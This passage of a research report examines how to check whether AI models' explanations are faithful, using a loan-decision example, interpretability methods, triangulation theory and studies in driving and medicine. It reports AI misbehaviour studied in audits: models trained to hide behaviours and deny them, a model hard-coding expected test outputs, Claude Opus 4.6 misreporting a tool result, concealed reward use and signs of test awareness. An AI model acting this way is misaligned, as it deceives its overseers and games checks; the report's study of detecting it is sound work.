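| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder features, chosen for rarity | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder features, chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A feature labelled "BMW brand" is active when the form mentions a BMW, even if the brand doesn't affect the model's answer. The logit lens likewise gave some field names high scores in every model. Gradients measure how much changing a field would change the answer, which is much closer to measuring whether the rule uses that field. The main experiment used features chosen by gradient, but these failed because their descriptions almost never mentioned any field on the form.

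The autoencoder's features may not suit a model retrained for one narrow task, because researchers had trained the autoencoder on general text. Zhong and colleagues tried mixing general text into the retraining, but the features still didn't help. They also had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the predictions. Its best version beat relevance patching by only one or two points, and the agent found no new source of information.

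### An upper limit on the gain

Zhong and colleagues also prove how much an internal method could add at best. Let D be the examples, V the model's explanation, W the output of the internal method, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which also sees X:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

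I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already has D, V and X. It is given here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the internal method adds 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √(½ × 0.02) = √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

The gain can't be negative because the best predictor could ignore W. The best predictor always chooses the likelier answer, so W can help only by changing the probability of "yes", and the average gain can't exceed the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality limits each change to the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities with and without W. The average of that divergence is the mutual information.

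If an explanation gives the whole rule correctly, Y is already known, the mutual information is zero, and no internal method can improve the prediction. If the explanation is missing or false, W can add more. But the formula gives only the most W could add for an ideal reader. On the truthful models, GPT-5.1 scored lower with circuit tracing than without it, which would never happen with an ideal reader.

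The formula describes adding an internal method to an explanation, but the main experiment gave GPT-5.1 only one or the other, so it doesn't show how well relevance patching and a true explanation would work together. The coding agent's final version did combine gradients with explanations. It scored 79.5 on the models that gave false explanations, less than a point above relevance patching alone.

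### From small models to a bank's model

The bank's loan form is rather like these tasks because it has named fields and a yes-or-no answer. But a real model may be hundreds of times larger than Gemma-2-2B, and its decision may depend on combinations of facts that no short tree describes. The explanations in these tasks also came after the answers, so they could not have influenced the answers. A chain of thought written before the answer may carry part of the computation, which could make it more useful to read. It could also make internal checks harder, since the postcode might affect the decision through hundreds of words of reasoning.

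A bank would also have far more than ten random examples. With three examples, relevance patching led by about 10 points on the models that gave no explanation or a false one, and its lead shrank as the number of examples grew. The bank could repeat its postcode test for every field on thousands of applications, and would then need less help from internal methods.

Some of the advantage may also come from GPT-5.1 making imperfect use of the examples. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples and combined their predictions by vote. It had no access to the models' internals, yet it scored 78.5 on the models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. The program did have an advantage, because it considered only decision trees and the rule was one.

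Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in harder ones. But some evidence from larger models suggests that autoencoder features and circuit tracing can help.

### Larger models that hide a behaviour

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Further training taught the models not to admit to these behaviours. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the investigator, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

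The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The most successful tool, which needed no access to activations, raised this to 58.0 per cent. It had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

Internal tools helped mainly with the easiest target models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received milder training against confessing. On these models, five internal tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points. This matters if a bank is checking a model because the model may be hiding something.

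Sparse autoencoders did help in one case, where a model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. Through conversation alone, the investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts. When sparse autoencoders showed it features about AI governance and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. But two tools that didn't use activations succeeded in 15 of 16.

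Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often failed to use helpful evidence from its tools. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the expected test results. The autoencoder surfaced features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tool.

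Planted behaviours may also make internal tools look better than they are. *Would this change your answer?* points out that narrow training often leaves concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt.

The researchers tested such cases using behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether changes like this would alter a model's behaviour. It did no better with autoencoder features, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) than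 with the transcript alone, and the same was true of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The causal link appeared in the output of natural language autoencoders for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that altered the behaviour. Zhong and colleagues found much the same weakness in features. The experiment didn't include gradients or patching, so it isn't evidence against the kind of method that did best in their tests.

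### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Internal methods appear more useful in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's pre-release checks. In one test, the model had to use a tool for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 as though the tool had returned it.

Autoencoder features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers suspected deceit. An attribution graph instead suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this influenced its answer more than the tool's 492 did.

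The deception features became active after the model wrote 491. An activation oracle also described the response as deceptive at that point. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced doubts such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concludes that the earlier calculation caused the false report, and that the model then recognised it as misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same order with natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions mentioned deception at the misreported number but not before it.

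The audit also examined why early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in other languages. One replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions of its activations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and an autoencoder feature for Russia became active just as early. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". These results led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

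These are good results, but they don't show how the researchers would have done without internal methods. *Would this change your answer?* reports that Claude Opus, given only a description of the behaviour, could guess the cause in each of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' four published debugging cases, including these two. A correct guess still needs confirming. Deceit and an earlier calculation were both plausible explanations for 491, and the attribution graph gave the researchers a reason to prefer one. A behavioural test might have given them one too, for example by rigging the tool on a calculation too hard for the model to do unaided.

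In another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the prompt indicated a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, converted them back into activations and used the difference to alter the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, which is strong evidence that it was using the reward. But the model had always given an odd number when the prompt contained no reward, so comparing the two prompts was enough to identify the cause.

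The bank can do the same with a postcode, but not when the possible cause is a suspicion the model formed for itself, such as that it is taking a test. Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in the descriptions for 26 per cent of problems on a well-known programming benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. No one can observe directly what the model suspected, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only whether the signs changed as expected. The signs became less common when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

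## What do agreement and disagreement between methods establish?

Suppose the bank's model says it refused an applicant because of debt and short employment, and three checks find no sign that the postcode played a part. How much three checks improve on one depends on whether they could all have missed the postcode for the same reason. Psychologists, epidemiologists and philosophers of science studied this question long before it arose for language models.

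### Similar and different methods

Campbell and Fiske's classic psychology paper, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), distinguishes reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, which is shown by agreement between very similar measurements. Agreement between very different measurements is some evidence of validity, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to. Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between reliability and validity. If the bank repeats its postcode test on the same forms and gets the same result, that shows reliability. If activation patching also gives that result, the agreement is closer to evidence of validity.

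Agreement between measurements is not enough to validate them, because a method can affect its own results. Campbell and Fiske discuss 1934 data on schoolchildren that included classmates' ratings and scores on a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy had a correlation of only 0.13 with courtesy scores on the word test. The ratings probably depended more on whether classmates liked a child than on the child's courtesy or honesty. Campbell and Fiske therefore also require that measurements of different things not correlate too strongly.

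The bank can apply the same requirement by scoring several fields with each method. If two methods both assign a large influence to the postcode, but also to the application's reference number, which should not matter, their agreement about the postcode is weak evidence of its influence.

Epidemiologists have the most practical rules, because they often can't run the experiments they want. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define triangulation as combining results from approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. The approaches must address the same causal question, and researchers should state the main biases of each. Where possible, they should also state the direction of each bias and choose approaches biased in opposite directions.

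For example, the bank could change only the postcode to test whether an applicant's neighbourhood affects decisions. This will probably understate the effect, since the rent and the employer's address still suggest the old district. Changing all three fields together will probably overstate it, because rent is also a legitimate factor in judging whether someone can repay a loan. If both tests show a large effect, neither bias explains it well. If only the second does, the rent itself may be responsible.

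Lawlor and colleagues do not count several statistical analyses of the same data as triangulation, because the same measurement errors and missing variables can distort them all. Such analyses can still show whether the result depends on the choice of statistical model. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (2024) adds that researchers should choose complementary approaches in advance. A bank that chose its methods after seeing the results could keep only the ones that agreed.

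### A worked example

Suppose that, before any test, the probability that an explanation is faithful is 0.6. A faithful explanation passes a certain test with probability 0.9, and an unfaithful one passes with probability 0.4. If the explanation passes:

P(faithful | pass) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.70 ≈ 0.77

Now add a second test with the same pass rates. If the tests err independently, a faithful explanation passes both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and an unfaithful one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16:

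P(faithful | two passes) = (0.6 × 0.81) / (0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.16) = 0.486 / 0.550 ≈ 0.88

But if the second test always gives the same result as the first, the probability stays at 0.77 after both pass. If it copies the first result half the time and is independent otherwise, two passes raise the probability to 0.82.

| Result | Probability that the explanation is faithful |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.60 |
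| One pass | 0.77 |
| Two passes, fully dependent | 0.77 |
| Two passes, independent | 0.88 |
| One pass and one failure, independent | 0.36 |
| One failure | 0.20 |
| Two failures, independent | 0.04 |

A failure changes the probability more than a pass does. A faithful explanation is only 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 times as likely to pass as an unfaithful one, because unfaithful explanations pass fairly often. Faithful explanations rarely fail, so an unfaithful one is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 times as likely to fail. With these tests, an explanation that passes one and fails one is more likely to be unfaithful than faithful.

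Extra tests may not help at all if they have a blind spot in common. Suppose one unfaithful explanation in ten has a fault that no available test can detect, and each test independently passes a third of the rest. A single test still passes 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 40 per cent of unfaithful explanations, as before. After n passes:

P(faithful | n passes) = 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ / [0.6 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.4 × (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)ⁿ)]

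| Tests passed | Independent errors | With the common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.84 |

With the blind spot, ten passes are weaker evidence of faithfulness than five. A faithful explanation would fail at least one of ten tests about 65 per cent of the time, but one with the undetectable fault would pass them all, so a perfect record may suggest that fault.

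### When are two tests independent?

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, state the condition behind this arithmetic. Let H be the hypothesis and E₁ and E₂ the two results. The strength of the combined evidence is the product of the separate strengths if:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

P(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | not H)

Two good tests will often agree because both detect whether the explanation is faithful. The condition requires that, once someone knows whether it is faithful, the result of one test doesn't help them predict the result of the other.

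Different equipment doesn't guarantee this. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported seeing a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome, with both light and electron microscopes. Most scientists now think it was produced by the way the samples were prepared. Stegenga and Menon also describe the 1944 experiments by Avery, MacLeod and McCarty, which gave six kinds of evidence that genes are made of DNA. Critics objected that all six depended on the same purified sample, which might have contained a little protein. The objection was reasonable even though the conclusion turned out to be right, since a shared error weakens the evidence from agreement without making the conclusion false.

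Two methods can safely share an assumption that is almost certainly true. For example, gradients and activation patching both assume that the software multiplies numbers correctly.

Two results can even support a claim separately but count against it together. In an example from Stegenga and Menon, half the suspects in a murder come from the town of La Jolla. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60 per cent are blond and 60 per cent have type A blood, but only 20 per cent have both traits. Of the other suspects, 40 per cent have both traits and the rest have neither. If the murderer is blond, the probability that they come from La Jolla rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and the same is true of type A blood. If the murderer has both traits, it falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived, but it shows why separate error rates are not enough to work out the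 combined strength of two tests.

The bank can estimate the combined rate directly if it has explanations it knows are unfaithful. It can get these from models with planted rules, like those Zhong and colleagues trained. Suppose each of two tests passes 40 out of 100 such explanations. If the tests' errors are independent, about 16 should pass both. If 35 pass both, and faithful explanations still pass both 81 per cent of the time, two passes raise the probability of faithfulness only to 0.78, hardly more than one pass does.

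Some philosophers don't think probabilistic independence is the right way to describe useful differences between methods. On a rival account, a second method helps if it can rule out another explanation for the first result. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) discusses the limits of that account too. Still, the account suggests a sensible question for a bank to ask before paying for another test: if the earlier results are wrong, what is the most likely reason, and would this test reveal it?

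### Shared errors in practice

Agreement between an explanation and a feature label can be weak evidence if the same model, or two closely related models, wrote both. Suppose a feature responds to districts with many seasonal workers. The loan applications that activate it often show short employment, so the labelling model calls it "unstable job". The explanation also cites short employment, so the label seems to confirm it. But both models may have learned from similar texts that lenders refuse people with short employment. *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) warns of this circularity when a judge comes from the same family as the model under test, and prefers human judges or fixed rules where possible.

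A good score may not show that the labels are correct. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues on causal claims in interpretability, cites work in which automatic labels scored well even on random structure. The bank could instead raise and lower the feature on forms where length of employment and district aren't correlated, and see which of the two the model's decisions follow.

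If test inputs are unrepresentative, quite different methods can all give misleading results. If all the bank's test forms come from one prosperous town, where postcodes hardly differ in wealth, the postcode test and activation patching may both show no effect. A third method applied to the same forms would probably show none either. The bank would do better to collect forms from other places before adding another method.

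Methods may also agree because they perform the same calculation. Suppose a model's refusal score is a weighted sum of the numbers on the form, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The gradient-times-input method multiplies the gradient for the first number, w₁, by the number itself, which gives w₁x₁. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives (x₁ − 0) × w₁, which is also w₁x₁. The two methods therefore agree perfectly for any such model.

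*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other equivalences of this kind. For some simple networks, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient. DeepLIFT approaches integrated gradients when the change in the input is small. Even methods that aren't equivalent can make the same error if both use the local gradient. For example, if the refusal score has levelled off at an applicant's debt ratio, the plain gradient and attribution patching would both attribute none of the score to debt.

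Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can control during training. If a bank trains its model so that two methods agree, their agreement is partly a result of that training and is no longer good evidence that either method is right.

Finally, a model might behave differently when it recognises a test, which could make every behavioural test misleading at once. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that in that case finite tests can't narrow the possible accounts of how the model behaves elsewhere to one.

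*Verdict Tier 4*, an undated page from a project on standards for interpretability, counts running activation patching twice with different settings as replication rather than triangulation. It recommends comparing the components each method finds and making the strongest claims only about the shared ones. The overlap is the number of components both methods found, divided by the number that at least one found. If two methods each select 20 attention heads and 15 of them are the same, the overlap is 15 / 25 = 0.6. The 15 shared heads are better candidates than the other 10, provided the methods don't depend on the same assumption.

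### Long's acceptance rule

Long sets a more formal standard for accepting a claim about a model's internals. The proposed mechanism must pass tests of necessity, sufficiency and invariance. The standard was designed for multilingual models, where a mechanism that seems to handle meaning may actually respond to the language of the text.

The bank could apply the rule to the claim that a certain group of components carries the debt ratio to the decision:

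1. *Necessity.* The bank disables the components on forms with high debt. The refusal score must fall by at least a set amount.
2. *Sufficiency.* It copies the components' activations from a form with low debt into a run with high debt. The score must move towards approval by at least a set amount.
3. *Invariance.* It repeats both tests on forms that state the same facts in other languages or layouts. The effects must keep the same direction and remain large enough. Copying activations between forms with the same debt ratio must change the score very little.

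The bank also controls for superficial cues by swapping components that track the form's language or layout, which should leave the decision nearly the same. For the swaps that test sufficiency, Long limits how far the copied activations may differ from the ones they replace.

Each intervention either produces the predicted result or doesn't, and the overall score is the share that do:

T = successful interventions / all interventions

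If 92 of 100 interventions succeed, and we assume beforehand that every value of T is equally likely, the estimate of T is (92 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 0.91, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.85 to 0.96. Long also requires a high score in every language or layout, so that good results on English forms can't hide poor results on Spanish ones.

The bank runs the same tests on random groups of components and on groups chosen because they respond to irrelevant details. It then sets the passing score at a level that few of these groups would reach. These controls are a valuable part of the proposal because a score of 0.91 is hard to interpret without them.

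Long presents a protocol without results, so we don't yet know how many real mechanisms would pass. Several groups of components could pass the tests for the same behaviour. The forms must also state the same facts. A true mechanism might fail the necessity test if another route takes over when the bank disables it. The rule also doesn't fully meet Lawlor and colleagues' definition, because the tests of necessity and sufficiency both overwrite activations, and both could go wrong if the model reaches a state it would never reach on its own. The bank should still run a separate test that changes only the form.

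### Naming the quantity

Methods can't confirm each other unless they measure the same thing. Joshi and colleagues argue that every claim about a model's internals should come with a named estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest level covers associations, such as whether an activation helps to predict refusal. The next covers interventions, such as whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. The highest covers counterfactuals about one case, such as whether the model would have approved a particular applicant if an activation had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one.

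"The postcode mattered" could therefore mean several things:

| Quantity | Method that estimates it |
|---|---|
| How well the activations predict whether the postcode is in a poor district | A probe |
| How many more decisions flip when the postcode changes than when nothing changes | Input swaps on many forms |
| How much this applicant's chance of refusal would fall with another postcode | Repeated runs of this applicant's form |
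| How much of the postcode's effect passes through certain components | Activation patching |

A probe and a set of input swaps that both "find the postcode" haven't confirmed the same claim.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about a single case largely unverifiable without controlled experiments. But a bank can give the model exactly the same form again, with no memory of the first decision, and change one field, which is impossible with a human loan officer. By running both versions repeatedly, the bank can estimate how much the change affects the chance of refusal. This is probably as close as anyone can get to saying what would have happened if that field had been different.

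Even when a quantity is well defined, several explanations may still fit the evidence. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available evidence can't distinguish. If poor postcodes and low rents always occur together in the bank's forms, the bank can't learn which one the model uses by observing its decisions on those forms. It has to create forms that have one without the other.

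### The disagreement problem

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies. 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described two conflicting explanations, one in which bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and one in which it counted against refusal.

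Krishna and colleagues then compared six attribution methods. Two of them, LIME and KernelSHAP, change the input many times and fit a simple model to the results. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input. They measured, among other things, how many of the top k features two explanations had in common:

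feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

Stricter versions also required the features to have the same rank or to push the prediction in the same direction.

For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed with integrated gradients, but these two pairs consistently disagreed with each other. The methods generally disagreed more on loan applications, which had 20 facts each. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. The models were much smaller than current language models, but a prompt and a chain of thought contain far more words than these articles, and the extra length is unlikely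 to make agreement easier.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to decide.

### Different answers to different questions

Some of these disagreements do not come from errors. Suppose a bank's refusal score rises by 0.05 for each percentage point of debt ratio and by 0.5 for each missed payment. An applicant has a debt ratio of 60 per cent and one missed payment, while the average applicant has a ratio of 55 per cent and no missed payments.

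| Method | Debt ratio | Missed payment | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.05 | 0.5 | Missed payment |
| Gradient × input | 0.05 × 60 = 3.0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | Debt ratio |
| Compared with the average applicant | 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | Missed payment |

All three rows are correct. The gradient gives the effect of one more unit, so it depends on whether the bank measures debt in percentage points or fractions. Gradient × input compares the applicant with someone who has no debt and no missed payments. The last row explains why this applicant did worse than most, which may be what they want to know.

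Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices like these. A subtler choice is how to represent an absent feature. A feature's Shapley value, which KernelSHAP estimates, is its average contribution to the prediction over every possible order of adding the features. The method therefore has to make predictions before some features have been added. It can fill in their values from random applicants, or only from applicants who match on the features already added. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only if the features are independent.

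Suppose a model uses only an applicant's rent, giving a score of 1 if the rent is low and 0 if it is high. Half of all applicants live in a poor district, and they are exactly the ones with low rents. An applicant from this district gets a score of 1, which is 0.5 above the average.

If the method fills in random values, adding the postcode never changes the prediction, so the postcode gets 0 and the rent gets 0.5. If it uses matching applicants, knowing the postcode is enough to predict a score of 1. The postcode then contributes 0.5 when the method adds it first and 0 when it adds it second:

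postcode = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25

The rent also gets 0.25. An engineer checking whether the model reads the postcode field would want the first answer. Someone concerned that people from poor districts get worse decisions would learn more from the second, because it shows that the postcode predicts the score even though the model never reads it.

Tests of a chain of thought can differ in the same way. The chains Zaman and Srivastava tested failed a hint test but passed tests of whether individual steps mattered. This can happen if a chain leaves out the hint but its steps still affect the answer.

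### Settling a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey say that the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually poorly defined. That seems right when the methods measure different quantities. But if both methods are supposed to estimate the effect of the same change, the bank can often make that change and compare the estimates with the result.

Suppose the explanations from the bank's model never mention the postcode. Swapping the postcode changes 17 per cent of decisions, but relevance patching gives it almost no influence. The bank should first check that both methods used the same model and similar forms. If they did, relevance patching may have missed the effect because it treats the attention pattern as fixed. The bank can test this by running a refused form with the other postcode and restoring only the original attention pattern. If the score moves back towards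 refusal, relevance patching missed an effect that the postcode has through the attention pattern.

Controls can also show which method is wrong. The bank could train a copy of its model to use the postcode and check that each method detects this. It could then apply the methods to the reference number and check that they find no influence. A method that fails the first check may be too weak, and one that fails the second probably reports influences that don't exist.

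The bank shouldn't settle disagreements between methods by majority vote. Three gradient methods that find no effect may all be making the same error, so they shouldn't outweigh one careful intervention that finds an effect. If a well-controlled experiment shows that the postcode changes decisions, the claim that it has no effect is false, however many other methods failed to find one. When the bank can't settle a disagreement, it can follow Lawlor and colleagues' suggestion and use the known biases of each approach to decide what further research to do. Until then, it should claim only what all the results support.

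The table shows which conclusions different results permit. "Effect" means an effect larger than chance in a test of the same model on suitable forms.

| Stated reasoning | Changing the postcode on the form | Patching the postcode's activations | Conclusion permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the postcode | No effect | No effect | The tests found no influence. One too small for them to detect remains possible. |
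| Doesn't mention the postcode | Effect | Effect | The postcode influences decisions, and explanations that leave it out when it mattered are incomplete. |
| Doesn't mention the postcode | Effect | No effect | The postcode still influences decisions. Patching may have missed the route. |
| Doesn't mention the postcode | No effect | Effect | Some components carry the postcode's influence, but other routes may cancel it or the change may be too small to alter decisions. |
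| Doesn't mention the postcode | Not tested | Not tested, but a probe detects it | The model encoded the postcode. Nothing follows about whether it used it. |
| Gives the postcode as a reason | Effect | Effect | The tests support this reason. The rest of the explanation remains unchecked. |
| Gives the postcode as a reason | No effect | No effect | The tests don't support this reason. It may be false, or the tests may be too weak. |

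These are conclusions about a group of decisions, not about any one applicant.

### What agreement can't show

If every method agrees that the model refused an applicant for having spent only eight months in a job, the bank knows the reason, but not whether people with short employment are less likely to repay, or whether refusing them is fair or lawful. To answer those questions, the bank needs repayment data and a judgement about the rule.

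Agreement about one factor is also weak evidence about others. The bank could firmly establish that the postcode had no effect and never discover that the model reacted to the applicant's first name. Testing every field would help, but the model might respond to a combination of fields or to the way the applicant wrote their answers.

Nor can past tests guarantee the next decision, although they can limit how often failures are likely to occur. Suppose the bank draws 300 decisions at random from those its model makes, checks each explanation properly, and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5 per cent gives:

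p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The bank can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates this limit. A limit of 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. A single failure among the 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

At a bank that makes 100,000 decisions a year, a rate of 1 per cent would still mean 1,000 faulty explanations. The limit also applies only to failures the check can detect. If the check catches 60 per cent of them, the true rate could be as high as 0.01 / 0.6, or about 1.7 per cent.

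The 300 tests must also be independent. Long warns that results sharing a starting example can make an estimate look more certain than it is. If the bank tests 30 applications in ten wordings each, and the wording never makes a difference, it has only 30 independent tests, and the limit is about 9.5 per cent. If the developer updates the model, or the bank starts lending to a different group of customers, the old sample no longer represents the bank's decisions, so the bank has to test again.

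## What has cross-checking found in medicine, finance, law and driving?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran checks like these on driving scenes, medical cases, loan applications, résumés and legal disputes. Most studies changed an input and looked at what happened to the model's answer and stated reasons. Few looked inside the model, and even fewer compared those findings with the reasons the same model gave. The studies mostly tested small open-weight models, or commercial models that developers have since replaced, so the exact percentages may not hold for systems on sale in late 2026.

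### Driving

Alpamayo-R1 is an open driving model from NVIDIA. It uses camera images to produce a short written explanation, such as "stop for the pedestrian ahead", and a path for the car. Separate parts of the model produce the text and the path, so nothing guarantees that they match. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) tested the model three times on each of 100 recorded scenes and reports an overall reasoning fidelity of 42.5 per cent, but much of that figure measures accuracy rather than faithfulness.

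The figure is the average of two scores. One compares the objects in the text with the labelled objects in the scene:

object score = objects mentioned and present / objects mentioned or relevant

This averaged 35.3 per cent. The other score, the share of cases in which the stated action matched the path, averaged 49.6 per cent.

A low object score shows that the text describes the road badly, but the text can still be faithful to the model's decision. This happens if the model overlooks a pedestrian, writes that the road is clear and drives on. Barez and colleagues imagine a different failure, in which a car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, and the text reports no obstacles. Engineers who trusted that text would look for the fault in the wrong place.

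In 94 cases, a third of those with usable labels, the text left out a pedestrian whom the labels placed within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side. Some of these people may have been on a pavement behind the car, where a good driver wouldn't have mentioned them either.

Comparing the text with the car's predicted path comes closer to testing faithfulness, because text that describes a stop should match what the model is about to do. When the text described a stop, the car was still moving at the end of the predicted path in 37.9 per cent of cases. When it described slowing down, the path did not match in 31 per cent of cases. Descriptions of keeping in lane or moving slightly sideways always matched. The test counts a stop only if the car is almost stationary by the end of the predicted path, so a car braking for a distant light could fail it.

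Mayumu and colleagues also give a mean consistency of 48.3 per cent, which is lower than the rate for any of these four actions. They don't explain the gap, but they may have counted cases as zero when their keyword search found no action. Even a match between text and path wouldn't establish why the car acted. A car may stop because of a red light even when its stated reason is a pedestrian.

To test cause and effect, the researchers blurred the front camera's images and covered a tenth of the picture. The text and the path both changed in 83.4 per cent of 265 runs, which the researchers classify as faithful, and only the path changed in 14.3 per cent. Neither figure shows much about faithfulness. Changing only the random seed produced different explanations for 88 of the 100 scenes, so the text would often have changed anyway, and a small shift in the path doesn't always require a new explanation.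 A more informative test would be to remove the pedestrian from the image and check whether the text and the path both change. The evidence is entirely behavioural, although the model's open weights would allow internal checks.

### Medicine

Misleading hints also sway models on medical questions. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They then added a line stating that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74 to 85 per cent of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in 51 per cent of its explanations, and the other two almost never did. Putting the correct answer in the same position in every worked example had almost no effect, although it had misled models in 2023.

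The researchers also asked for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. When they blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again, the answer changed for only about 10 per cent of the steps. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models and 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept a model had cited changed its answer 23.3 per cent of the time. They treat cited concepts whose removal made no difference as rationalisations.

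That conclusion is too strong, because exam cases usually contain several findings that support the same diagnosis. One of Afolabi and colleagues' questions describes a baby with recurrent infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in the white blood cells. Together these suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. A doctor would probably make the same diagnosis if the question didn't mention the silver hair, but could still truthfully give it as a reason when it did.

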